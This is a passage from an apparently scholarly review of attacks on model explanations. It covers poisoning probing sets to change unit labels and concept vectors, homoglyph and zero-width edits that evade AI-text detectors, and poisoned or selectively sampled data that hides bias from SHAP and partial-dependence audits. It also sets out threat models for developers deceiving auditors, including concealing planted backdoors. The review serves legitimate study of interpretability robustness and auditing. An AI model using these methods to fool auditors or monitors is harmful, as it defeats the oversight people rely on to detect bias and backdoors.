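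An attacker would need passages that strongly activate the feature but appear to be about something else. Existing experiments demonstrate parts of this. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) shows that constructed text can activate a neuron far more strongly than anything in an ordinary corpus. But these phrases still concerned the neuron's real subject, so a description based on them might well be correct. The one-token attacks could switch on features that belonged to an unrelated text, though switching a feature on is easier than making a passage one of its strongest examples. They also switched off well-understood features on passages from an outside corpus that had strongly activated them. In a poisoned corpus, that would remove genuine examples from the ranking, and others would move up to replace them.

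The attack could be harder against the 2024 procedure because its 40 passages come from different levels of activation, not just the top. An attacker who controlled only the strongest examples would leave the second model many genuine ones, and it might describe both subjects or treat the poisoned passages as exceptions. It would take an experiment to find out whether a few poisoned passages can outweigh the rest.

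### What "imperceptible" can mean for text

Text has no close equivalent of a pixel budget. Every pixel in an image can change by 2/255, but the smallest change to a text is one character, which a reader may notice.

In the strictest sense, an edit is imperceptible if the text looks the same on the screen. Two kinds of edit can achieve this. One inserts zero-width characters, which *DetectRL-X* (2026) describes as invisible to readers but disruptive to the tokenizer. The other replaces letters with look-alikes, such as the Latin "a" with the Cyrillic "а". *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) confirmed that both kinds survived transmission as text messages and displayed identically on Android and iPhone.

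Replacing letters with look-alikes can have a large effect because the model processes character codes, not shapes. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), replacing about 15 characters per text let 13% of AI-written samples evade a detector that had caught them all. Replacing about 60 raised this to 41%. Look-alike letters turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones, so they would probably change a model's activations too. None of these experiments measured feature labels or steering vectors.

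A weaker standard allows visible changes as long as the text remains natural and keeps its meaning. Aidakhmetov and colleagues aimed for this standard. Most of their substitutions read like paraphrases, but some changed the meaning, such as "recipe" to "receipt" or "Japan" to "China". They asked a language model to look for harmful or tampered entries, and it flagged 17 of 960 poisoned texts and none of the clean ones. Eleven of the 17 came from a single prompt about explaining a refrigerator to a ten-year-old, where the edit had replaced the refrigerator with something like a bartender. A person who reads one of the other texts without the original has little reason to suspect it.

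Counting edits is a poor way to judge whether a change is noticeable or preserves a sentence's meaning. The 2025 autoencoder attacks changed only one token, but that token could be almost anything, and a stray word in a ten-word sentence is easy to see. A single edit can also reverse a sentence's meaning, for example by deleting "not".

Edits that meet the strictest standard of imperceptibility are the hardest for people to notice and the easiest for software to detect. A few lines of code can list every zero-width character and every Cyrillic letter inside an English word, but they would not flag a well-chosen synonym.

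## Experiments on the reference data behind feature-importance explanations

Many models work on tables instead of pictures or text, with one row per person and one column per feature, such as age or income. Explanations of these models usually describe how much each feature affects the predictions, and they also depend on a dataset. Researchers have attacked the data used by two popular methods, partial dependence and SHAP, either by altering records or by choosing which genuine records to supply.

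### Partial dependence

Partial dependence is the average prediction as one feature varies. The analyst sets that feature to the same value $z$ in every row, leaves the other columns alone and averages the model's predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_c(X, z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f\left(X_i^{c=z}\right)$$

Here $X_i^{c=z}$ is row $i$ with feature $c$ set to $z$. Repeating this for many values of $z$ gives a curve.

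Suppose a model puts the risk of heart disease at 0.5 for every 40-year-old. It puts the risk for 60-year-olds at 0.8 if they have high blood pressure and 0.4 if they don't.

| Share of rows with high blood pressure | Average prediction at 40 | Average prediction at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Lowering the share from 50% to 10% turns a rising curve into a falling one, even though the model and the age column stay the same. This is possible because the effect of age depends on blood pressure. If a model adds up a separate term for each feature, changing the other columns can only move the whole curve up or down.

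### Altering the records

Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek (2021), in *Fooling Partial Dependence via Data Poisoning*, searched for altered tables in two ways. Their genetic algorithm starts with many copies of the table, adds random noise to them and swaps columns between them. It then favours the copies whose curves best serve the attacker's goal and repeats the process. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any model. Their gradient-based algorithm is more efficient but needs a model with usable gradients, such as a neural network. It resembles projected gradient descent on pixels, but with no fixed limit on the size of the changes.

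Either algorithm can run a targeted attack or a robustness check. The targeted attack minimises the mean squared difference between the curve and one the attacker has drawn, while the robustness check moves the curve as far as possible from the original. Neither changes the column being explained.

The experiments used an artificial regression problem and a heart disease dataset with 13 variables, of which the attacks could change only the continuous ones. In both cases, targeted attacks could change whether a neural network's curve rose or fell.

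In their robustness checks on the heart data, Baniecki and colleagues report squared differences. Taking square roots gives typical changes in the predicted probability of about 0.1 percentage points for a linear model, 0.4 for a random forest (an average of many decision trees), 2.2 for a neural network and 2.8 for a single deep decision tree. These shifts are small, but they may be enough to reverse a nearly flat curve. In an example with another kind of classifier, one poisoned table made the prediction appear to rise with age and another made it appear to fall.

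More complex models were generally easier to attack. With gradient boosting, which adds trees one after another, the typical change grew from 0.1 points with 10 trees to 1.8 with 320. Random forests, however, became more stable with more trees. Irrelevant columns also made attacks more effective. Adding eight of them before training made the squared change for one neural network more than five times as large.

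A later test found that success depends heavily on the data. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, ran the genetic attack on neural networks for three datasets. It could usually change the curves drastically for a diabetes dataset, but often had little effect on an artificial one. They also proved a limit on the damage:

$$|\mathrm{PD}_c - \mathrm{PD}'_c| \le 2B \cdot d_{\mathrm{TV}}$$

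Here $B$ is the largest absolute value the model can predict, and $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the clean and poisoned data. For a classifier, $B$ is 1, so a distance of 0.05 can move the curve by at most 0.1. The distance compares the joint distributions of all the other features, so it can be large even when each column looks normal by itself.

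### SHAP and its background sample

SHAP explains a single prediction by comparing it with predictions for other records, called the background sample. The calculation starts from a background record and replaces its feature values, one at a time and in random order, with those of the record being explained. A feature's attribution is the average change in the prediction when that feature is replaced, taken over all orders and background records.

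Suppose a loan model adds 0.2 to every man's score, and the applicant is a woman. Gender contributes −0.2 to her score if the background data contains only men, but −0.1 if half of the people in it are women.

The background sample is often small. When a dataset has more than 100 rows, some of the main explainers in the SHAP software library use only 100 rows, chosen at random.

### Choosing among genuine records

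In *Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2022) show that a company can hide a model's reliance on gender without altering any record. In their scenario, the model gives women lower scores than men, and the company argues that legitimate features explain the gap. An auditor has the model's scores for everyone but must rely on the company for a sample of full records. SHAP then compares each woman in the sample with each man, and the average attributions $\Phi_i$ of all the features add up to the gap:

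$$\sum_i \Phi_i = \text{mean score of women} - \text{mean score of men}$$

If gender accounts for much of the gap, the company may not deploy the model. The company therefore picks the women at random and the men selectively.

For each man $j$ in its data, the company computes $\varphi_j$, the attribution gender would get if he were the whole background sample. It then looks for weights $\omega_j$, which set how likely each man is to enter the sample. When the attribution of gender is negative, as here, the problem is

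$$\min_{\omega} \; -\sum_j \omega_j \varphi_j + \lambda \, W(\mathcal{B}, \mathcal{B}_\omega)$$

The first term pushes the attribution up towards zero. The second penalises the Wasserstein distance between the true distribution of men's scores and the biased one, which is the average distance scores would have to move to turn one into the other. The company tries several values of $\lambda$ and keeps the one that hides gender best while rarely triggering the auditor's tests.

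Replacing one man with another who has the same score adds nothing to this penalty. Suppose gender contributes −0.30 when measured against half of the men and −0.10 when measured against the other half, with the same range of scores in both halves. A random sample of men gives about −0.20. If four fifths of the sample come from the −0.10 half, the result is −0.14. Other features must then account for more of the gap, because the total hardly changes.

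Like the attack on partial dependence, this one works only if features interact. In a model that adds up separate terms, $\varphi_j$ would be the same for every man, so it wouldn't matter which men the company chose.

Laberge and colleagues ran 46 attacks with samples of 200, using neural networks, random forests and boosted trees.

| Dataset | Prediction | Sensitive feature | Median cut in its attribution |
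|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race | About 90% |
| Marketing | Subscribing to a bank deposit | Age | About 90% |
| Adult Income | Income over $50,000 | Gender | About 50% |
| Communities | Below-median violent crime | Share of white residents | About 50% |

In one Adult Income example, the attack moved gender from the most negative attribution to the sixth most negative. Hiding several related features at once is harder. In preliminary tests on gender, relationship and marital status together, the attack considerably reduced two of the attributions but left the third about the same or slightly larger.

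#### The tests the sample had to pass

The auditor's defence consists of two statistical tests on the model's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the supplied sample and a sample that the auditor draws from the full list of scores. The Wald test compares the supplied sample's mean score with the mean for the whole group. The auditor applies both tests separately to the women and the men, with thresholds set so that an honest company has at most a 5% chance of failing any of the four. These tests consistently failed to detect the selection.

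However, with 200 records in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at this setting detects a difference only if the cumulative distributions are at least about 16 percentage points apart at some score. The auditor already has every score, so they could compare the supplied sample with the full list instead of a second sample, which would lower the threshold to 11 or 12 points. A larger sample would lower it further, but even a perfect match in scores wouldn't prove that the company had chosen the men at random.

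Laberge and colleagues also tried the genetic algorithm on the SHAP background data. On Marketing and Communities, the tests soon detected the manipulation. On Adult Income they detected it less often, but the algorithm reduced the attribution by only about 15%, even after two and a half hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the genetic algorithm's objective doesn't penalize moving away from the original data. Baniecki and colleagues had suggested adding such a penalty in future work.

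### Three meanings of "undetectable"

Each group of researchers kept something close to the original, but they chose different things.

| | Altered pixels | Altered records | Selected records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays similar | Every pixel value in each image | The distribution of values in each column | The distribution of the model's scores |
| Evidence of stealth | Small budgets and inspection by eye | A measured distance between distributions | Two statistical tests |
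| What could still expose the attack | Comparison with the original images | Unlikely combinations of values | The other features of the full dataset |

The evidence is weakest for altered records. In the age example, Baniecki and colleagues changed only blood pressure and maximum heart rate, and they report an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.021 to 0.027 between the old and new distributions, where 0 means identical. But if the average includes the 11 columns that the attack left alone, the two altered columns moved about six times as far as the average. Column-by-column distances also don't measure relationships between columns. Shuffling the blood pressures among the patients would leave every column's distribution unchanged but give many patients implausible records.

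When a company biases a sample by selecting which records to include, inspecting individual rows reveals nothing because every row is genuine. Comparing files with their originals reveals altered pixels and records, but detecting a biased selection also requires knowing how the company should have drawn the sample.

### What carries over to internal units

These studies extend the image evidence to other kinds of data and to models that aren't neural networks. Their most useful addition is an attack that selects reference data instead of altering it. If this works for unit labels too, an attacker could weaken the label "bus" by leaving out the bus pictures that activate the unit most strongly. The remaining pictures would be unaltered, so a limit on pixel changes would be irrelevant. No one appears to have tested this on unit labels, and the size of the effect on SHAP doesn't indicate how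 many pictures an attacker would have to leave out.

Partial dependence and SHAP relate a model's inputs to its outputs, and neither experiment examined a unit inside a network. An analyst could apply SHAP to a unit's activation rather than the model's final score, but the result would still be a list of influential inputs. These explanations are averages, so they change gradually, as concept vectors do, and not suddenly, as a unit's label does. An attacker who alters records has a few columns to change instead of thousands of pixels, and so will usually need to change each value more.

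### Later attacks and replies

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) point out that an auditor could forbid biased sampling, then show a way around such a rule. They left the model unchanged and grouped ages into ranges in the data supplied to SHAP, a routine step in data preparation. For one person in a US census dataset, this moved age from the most important feature to the fifth most important. They offer no technical defence, but recommend that audits cover how a company prepares its data.

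The attack in *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) swaps scores between people before the explanation is computed and leaves the reference data unchanged. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) combines SHAP with another explanation method to resist models that behave differently when they detect an explainer's artificial inputs. It isn't designed for biased reference data, where the model behaves normally. *RelShap* (2026), which presents a new way to compute SHAP-style explanations, treats the choice of reference data as negligible as long as its distribution matches that of the training data. That is reasonable for an honest analyst, but an attacker can pass a check that covers only the scores.

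The most informative reply concerns a fairness measure instead of an explanation. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) tested how far a company could raise its disparate impact ratio by choosing what data to submit. This ratio is the rate of favourable decisions for the worse-off group divided by the rate for the better-off group, and regulators often require at least 0.8. A supervisor with access to the full dataset applied seven tests, some of which also covered people's other features. The table gives the highest ratio that passed all seven when the company only reweighted genuine records.

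| Dataset | True ratio | Sample of 10% | Sample of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| US census, income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| US census, public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | No improvement |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Larger samples made manipulation harder, but the company could still reach 0.8 on two of these datasets with a fifth of the data. The tests easily caught methods that used gradients to alter people's features, which agrees with Laberge and colleagues' findings for the genetic algorithm. Lafargue and colleagues recommend large samples, several different tests and, where possible, an auditor who chooses the records. Their samples had 500 to 4,000 people, so the same tests would probably be much less effective on the 200 records per group in the SHAP attack.

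## How much explanations vary without an attacker, and what theory guarantees

Two honest researchers with different probing sets can get different labels for the same unit, so a changed label alone isn't a sign of tampering. Part of this variation is sampling error, which shrinks as the set grows. The rest comes from differences between the collections the images come from, such as how often they show dogs, and adding more images from the same collections doesn't remove it.

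### Two collections of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one network with two probing sets. The network was a ResNet18 that classifies places. The sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103, both of which are parts of Broden. In both sets, Network Dissection gave 123 units a label that scored above its cut-off of 0.04. For about half of these units, the two labels were very different. (The main text counts 60 such units and the appendix 69.)

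| Unit | Label with ADE20k | Label with Pascal | Score with ADE20k | Score with Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| 318 | computer | TV | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The researchers count the labels for units 9 and 318 as similar and the other three pairs as different. Some of the disagreement must arise because each collection has its own list of concepts.

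A unit might also respond to both pool tables and horses, with each collection revealing one of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked for such units and found that only 7 of the 69 scored above 0.04 for both labels. This check may miss some, because a concept that covers less than 4% of the area a unit marks can't reach a score of 0.04.

Concept vectors differed even more. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, the researchers trained one vector on each collection. Both sets of vectors worked well on their own collection, ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 90% of the time. But the average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was about 0.08. In a layer of 512 units, two random directions usually have a cosine between −0.09 and 0.09, so the two vectors were hardly more alike than random directions.

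Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the explanations differ because the two collections contain different images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. They recommend a probing set that resembles the network's training images. To measure the resemblance, they suggest retraining only the network's last layer on the probing images, with the network's original predictions as the target. When they did this, the retrained network matched 75.7% of the original predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. For a bird classifier probed with its own test images, the figure was 89.3%.

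The study covers a single scene classifier, so the share of labels that change may be quite different for other networks.

### Four collections of text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found the same problem in a language model. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. For each unit in a sample from the last layer, they listed the ten sentences in a collection that activated it most. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list without knowing whether it held the sentences that activated the unit most or a random selection.

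Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the lists for units, compared with 14% of the random lists. But a unit's pattern depended on the collection, and each unit had 2.5 different patterns on average. On Quora, unit 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. On one of the Wikipedia sets it responded most to sentences that begin with a date, and in the novels to characters taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

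Random directions in the layer produced patterns just as often, in 82% of the lists. A clear theme among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a unit represents that theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the themes arise because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences farthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the activation space, so the sentences farthest out in a given direction differ between collections. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

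Some units do have a consistent meaning. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a unit's activation rose. This happened for 23–30% of unit-word pairs within a single collection and for 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. They advise testing any interpretation on several collections.

On Quora, the most unusual 1% of sentences (about 1,640), meaning those farthest from the others, also filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists of all 768 units. Someone who replaced them would change nearly half of the examples across the whole layer, although other unusual sentences might move up and show the same themes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the illusion persisted when they left these sentences out.

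Swapping one collection for another replaces every input, so its effect isn't directly comparable with that of an attack on 4% of a set. But it shows that whoever chooses the collection may be able to change a label without altering any individual input, much as the company in the SHAP attack chose which men to submit.

### Sampling error in concept vectors

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* isolates sampling error by keeping the concept images fixed and drawing new random negatives from the same pool. It shows that the vector's variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of negatives, so using ten times as many cuts the variance to about a tenth. The same relationship held in experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models.

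The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often fell at first and then levelled off, probably because the sensitivities of some pictures are near zero and keep changing sign. Averaging the scores from several runs divides the variance by the number of runs. An analyst with 2,000 random images should therefore divide them among many runs to get a stable score, but use them all in one run to get a stable vector.

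### Labelling as learning in reverse

Yan and colleagues have worked out how large sampling error can be for unit labels. They compare labelling, which is a search for a concept that matches a unit in a fixed network, to training, which is a search for a network that matches fixed correct answers. Both searches pick the candidate that does best on limited data, and with enough candidates, one may do well by luck.

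Learning theory has a standard way to limit the role of luck, and it is easiest to follow for the accuracy score. Treat the unit as either on or off in each image, and each concept as either present or absent. The score is the share of images in which the two agree. If the $n$ images are independent random draws, the measured score for one concept differs from its true score by more than $r$ with probability at most $2e^{-2nr^2}$. For a list of $|C|$ concepts, the chance that at least one score is this far off is at most $|C|$ times as large. Setting that chance to $\delta$ and solving for $r$ gives

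$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 images, 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), $r$ is about 0.023. The winning concept's score may be 0.023 too high and a better concept's 0.023 too low, so the winner's true score is at most 0.046 below the best on the list. A concept that leads by more than 0.046 in the probing set therefore has the highest true score. Four times as many images would halve these margins, while a list 100 times as long, with 100,000 concepts, would raise $r$ only to 0.028.

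These small margins matter because accuracy scores are close together. If a unit is on in 5% of images, a label for a concept that never appears still matches the unit in the other 95% and scores 0.95. A perfect label scores 1, so a shortfall of 0.046 is almost the whole difference between a useless label and a perfect one.

For this reason, *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) advises against relying on accuracy alone. One of its tests deleted half of a concept's annotations at random, which should make the concept a worse match for its unit. Intersection over union fell noticeably for 94% of units, but accuracy did so for only 24%, because most images neither activate the unit nor show the concept.

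### Rare concepts

Scores that ignore the irrelevant images are computed from fewer images, so their sampling error is larger. The table shows what the formulas of Yan and colleagues give for a unit that is on in 5% of 10,000 images, again with 1,000 concepts and 95% confidence. The two concepts, which appear in 5% and 0.1% of images, come from their simulations.

| Score | What it measures | Possible error, common concept | Possible error, rare concept |
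|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all images in which unit and concept agree | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | Share of the unit's active images that show the concept | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Intersection over union | Overlap as a share of images with either | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Recall | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| AUROC | Chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it | 0.11 | 0.73 |

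Only ten of the 10,000 images show the rare concept, so the error for recall and AUROC can be as large as 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee almost worthless. Reducing this possible error to 0.10 would take about 530,000 images. For intersection over union, the possible error is smaller but still far larger than the true score in this example, 0.018.

The formulas give upper limits on the error, and typical errors are smaller. Yan and colleagues simulated 1,000 probing sets for each concept and found the same general pattern. For the rare concept, AUROC and recall were much less accurate than precision and intersection over union.

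### The bootstrap

Yan and colleagues also propose a practical check, based on a statistical technique called the bootstrap, that works with any labelling method.

1. Draw images at random from the probing set, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original.
2. Label the unit using the new set.
3. Do this 100 times and count how often each label appears.
4. Starting with the most common label, collect labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

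The result is a set of candidate labels, and a large set is a sign that the evidence is weak. The table shows how often the most common label appeared and how many labels it took, on average, to cover 90% of the runs.

| Network | Network Dissection: most common label | Labels needed | CLIP-Dissect: most common label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79% | 2.1 | 67% | 3.1 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 91% | 1.3 | 51% | 5.9 |
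| ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network | 28% | 7.0 | 54% | 5.6 |

For ResNet-50, about a fifth of the Network Dissection runs disagreed with the most common label. The designed attack of Srivastava and colleagues changed 99% of the labels tested in the last stage of a ResNet-50, far more than resampling does. On ConvNeXt, however, Network Dissection's label usually changed even without an attack, so a changed label there would be weak evidence that an attack had worked.

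The check takes little extra compute because the network has to process each image only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt, 100 runs added about 30% to the total time.

Yan and colleagues also prove that the candidate set probably contains the right label if this label is on the list and its true score leads every other by some minimum amount. The set can miss the right label only if at least 95 of the 100 runs are wrong, which is very unlikely when each run is usually right. A slightly smaller lead can greatly weaken the guarantee. When the score is accuracy, with the same 10,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the upper bound on the chance of error in one run rises from 0.7% for a lead of 0.05 to 67% for a lead of 0.04.

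The proof has a weakness, because it treats the runs as independent trials although they all draw on one original set. If that set happens to favour the wrong concept, most of the runs will repeat the mistake. The bootstrap can measure how firmly a probing set supports a label, but it can't tell whether the set is representative. (The formula in the main text also gives a guarantee of zero when all 100 runs agree, which can't be what the authors intended.)

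### How far poisoning can move a score

The error bound holds only when images are drawn independently at random, so it doesn't cover an attacker who looks at the whole set before choosing which images to alter. Yan and colleagues don't consider attackers. The argument that follows therefore goes beyond their paper, but it uses little more than counting.

If the analyst fixes the unit's activation threshold in advance, whether the unit is on in an image depends only on that image. Altering a fraction $p$ of the images therefore changes each label's accuracy score by at most $p$. In the worst case, the leading label loses $p$ and the runner-up gains $p$, so the leader is guaranteed to stay ahead only if its lead is more than $2p$.

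A simple example reaches this limit. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a bus but no bed and switch the unit on. If the attacker alters them so that the unit stays off, they stop agreeing with "bus" and start agreeing with "bed", since the bed is absent and the unit is off. Agreement with "bus" falls by 0.01 and agreement with "bed" rises by 0.01, so altering 1% of the images shrinks the lead of "bus" by 0.02.

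This limit doesn't depend on the number of images. If an attacker may have altered 4% of a set of 10,000, the lead in the set has to be more than 0.126 to rule out a wrong label, with 0.046 covering sampling error and 0.08 covering poisoning. With unlimited data, the 0.046 would fall to zero but the 0.08 would remain. More data reduces the 0.08 only if the attacker can't alter the same share of the new images.

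For many units, no label can meet this standard. If a unit is on in 5% of images, a perfect label scores only 0.05 higher than a concept that never appears. The guarantee therefore covers no label for that unit once an attacker can alter 2.5% of the images.

A close parallel in learning theory is the adversary in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999), who sees all the training examples and then chooses which to replace. If the adversary replaces a share $\eta$ on average, no learning algorithm can guarantee an error below $2\eta$, except in trivial cases. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares this adversary with one who can replace only a random selection of examples. Against the second adversary, the best achievable error is $\eta/(1-\eta)$ for learners that don't make random choices. At a rate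 of 4%, the two limits are 8% and about 4.2%, so choosing the examples nearly doubles this limit on the error.

These theorems are about training classifiers, but the same counting argument applies to labelling units. Suppose a unit matches "bus" perfectly, and "bus" and "bed" differ on 8% of the images. An attacker who alters half of those images can make both concepts fit equally well. No labelling method can then determine from the altered set alone which concept was right.

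#### Moving thresholds and other scores

In practice, labelling methods use moving thresholds, which can weaken even the $2p$ guarantee. Suppose the unit always counts as on in the 500 images that activate it most. If the attacker pushes 100 pictures of beds into that group, 100 unaltered pictures drop out. If the pictures that drop out showed buses, the lead of "bus" shrinks by 0.04, or $4p$. The effect can be larger if the method pools activations from every position in every image and counts an image as active when any part of it is. One altered picture with strong activations throughout could then displace small active regions in many others.

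Intersection over union also gives less protection than accuracy, even with a fixed threshold. For the common concept in the simulations, 700 images contain the concept or activate the unit, and 300 do both, so the score is 0.43. If the attacker switches the unit off in 100 of those 300 images, which is 1% of the set, the score drops by 0.14 to 0.29, while accuracy would drop by only 0.01. Intersection over union is more informative because it ignores images that neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, but this also gives each altered image more weight.

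These calculations all assume that the attacker can switch the unit on or off in any image they alter. A small pixel budget will often make this impossible, so a label with a lead below $2p$ may well survive a real attack.

### Why agreement doesn't reveal poison

Based on the arithmetic of resampling, a poisoned label would probably be stable under the bootstrap in most cases. This too is an inference, since Yan and colleagues applied the method only to clean images.

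In the bus example, the attacker altered 4.0% of 63,296 images. Each resample contains the same share of altered images on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.08 percentage points, so the share is between 3.85% and 4.15% in about 95% of resamples. So if "bed" has a clear lead in the poisoned set, it will also lead clearly in nearly all resamples, and the analyst will see strong agreement on the wrong label.

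The bootstrap might expose an attack that depends on very few images. Each image is missing from about 37% of resamples, so a label that depends on one altered image would disappear in some of them. But clean labels with a narrow lead also disappear in some resamples, as the ConvNeXt results show, so the analyst still couldn't tell poisoning from ordinary uncertainty. Voting over separate parts of the data differs from the bootstrap in that each altered image can affect only one part.

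## Who could alter a probing set, and why

Resampling probably can't expose most poisoned labels, so trust in a label depends partly on who has handled the images. An attacker needs a way to change the images, enough knowledge of the model to compute useful changes, and something to gain from a false explanation. Four kinds of people might meet these conditions.

| Attacker | What they can change | What they know of the model | What they might gain |
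|---|---|---|---|
| Developer who supplies data to an auditor | Every image, and the choice of images | Everything | Hiding a bias, or inventing a harmless explanation |
| Contributor to a shared concept set | The images they contribute | Which public networks people tend to study | Discrediting sound models, or misleading many analysts at once |
| Someone who intercepts the data | Whatever passes through their hands | Little, unless the model is public | Sabotaging one audit |
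| Insider | Whatever their account can write to | Often everything | Any of these, on someone else's behalf |

### A formal threat model

Brown and Kvinge set out the threat formally for concept-based methods such as TCAV. They treat the method as a function $T$ with four inputs: the model $f$, the concept examples $P$, the negative examples $N$ and the thing to be explained, $I$, which for TCAV is a set of pictures of one class. The attacker replaces $P$ with an altered set $\hat{P}$, in which no pixel value has moved by more than $\epsilon$. If $F$ measures how much two explanations differ, an untargeted attacker solves

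$$\max_{\hat{P}} \; F\big(T(f, P, N, I),\; T(f, \hat{P}, N, I)\big)$$

A targeted attacker wants the concept to score as a different concept would, one with examples $P'$ and negatives $N'$, and solves

$$\min_{\hat{P}} \; F\big(T(f, P', N', I),\; T(f, \hat{P}, N, I)\big)$$

Brown and Kvinge illustrate untargeted and targeted attacks with a classifier for stop signs. An untargeted attack could make "red" look unimportant to the classifier. A targeted attack could make "blue sky" look as important as "red" really is, so that the classifier seems to depend on the weather. Either result would cast doubt on a model that works properly.

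The attacker must be able to read and write the concept images, before or after someone collects them, and must have the model or a substitute for it. They don't need to know which explanation method the analyst will use, as long as it trains a linear classifier on the examples.

Unit labels fit the same scheme, although Brown and Kvinge don't discuss them. $P$ is the whole probing set, $I$ is the unit, and there are no separate negatives. $F$ is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, so the attack on labels needs a smoother surrogate objective.

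Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples a single point of failure, because researchers may store a small set centrally and reuse it many times. One alteration could therefore distort every later analysis that uses the set. They add that where the reasons for a model's predictions matter almost as much as the predictions, this could lead someone to take a sound model out of service.

The argument is convincing about how far the damage could spread, but reuse also leaves many copies of the original set on other people's computers. Anyone who compares a later version with one of these copies will see the change. An attacker would do better to alter the images before the set's first release, when no clean copy has circulated. The threat model allows for this, since it covers access before collection.

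### The developer under audit

Srivastava and colleagues describe an auditor who labels the units of a vision model and looks for any that respond to particular skin colours. The auditor can't collect images for every task that models perform, so the developer provides the probing set and the auditor checks it by looking through the images. A developer who knows that the model is biased has a reason to send altered images.

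The developer is in the strongest position of the four attackers. The developer has the model, can repeat the labelling until the result looks harmless, and can leave pictures out as well as alter them, as the company did when it chose which men to submit for SHAP. An untargeted attack, which is easier than a targeted one, is also enough to hide a bias.

Still, nobody appears to have tried the attack on a unit that responds to skin colour. In the 2023 experiments, the attack failed on units labelled with colours. That failure may matter less here, because skin appears in far fewer pictures than colours do, and the developer could alter every picture that shows it. A harder problem is that several units may respond to skin colour, and the developer would have to hide them all in one set of images. No experiment has tested this.

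The scenario also requires an auditor with no images of their own. This is implausible for a model that classifies everyday scenes, since the newer labelling methods accept ordinary photographs without annotations. It is more plausible in medicine, where suitable images are scarce and confidential. Srivastava and colleagues cite work that applies unit labels to networks for brain tumour segmentation and other medical image analysis, and Brown and Kvinge cite uses of concept-based methods in health care. An auditor of such a network might have to rely on the developer's scans.

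A developer might prefer to invent a reassuring explanation, for example by making a medically sensible concept look important to a diagnosis that really depends on a quirk of the scanner. Brown and Kvinge's experiments used this kind of targeted attack on a concept set to make "corgi" look important for recognising honeycomb. The attack needs only a few dozen altered images, but that is also few enough for an auditor to inspect closely.

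Some people also use explanations to look for backdoors, which saboteurs plant to make a model misbehave when its input contains a secret pattern, such as a small patch in one corner. Vassilev and colleagues describe a method that compares explanations of clean and suspect models. A supplier who had planted a backdoor might not need to alter any pictures, because a probing set without the pattern may never activate the units responsible.

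### Contributors to shared sets

A contributor can change only the pictures they provide, but that may be enough for some concepts. The 40 "striped" pictures in the zebra experiment came from a public collection of textures, and one person could supply that many.

The contributor doesn't know which networks analysts will study, so the attack has to work on networks it wasn't designed for. When Brown and Kvinge tried token pushing on two such networks, it clearly lowered the "striped" score in all but one of the eight layers tested. Changes aimed at one layer also often worked about as well on others, but Brown and Kvinge call the transfer between network designs only moderate.

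The same attacker would have much less control over unit labels, since no experiment has shown that the attack carries over to another network. A contributor to a collection like Broden would therefore have to target one unit in a widely studied network with public weights. The altered pictures might change that unit's label for everyone who uses the new version of the collection, but their effect on other networks would be unpredictable.

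The contributor also can't be sure of benefiting, because they can't choose which classes or models the false scores will affect. Such an attack is more useful for discrediting a method or wasting other people's time than for protecting one particular model.

### Interception and insiders

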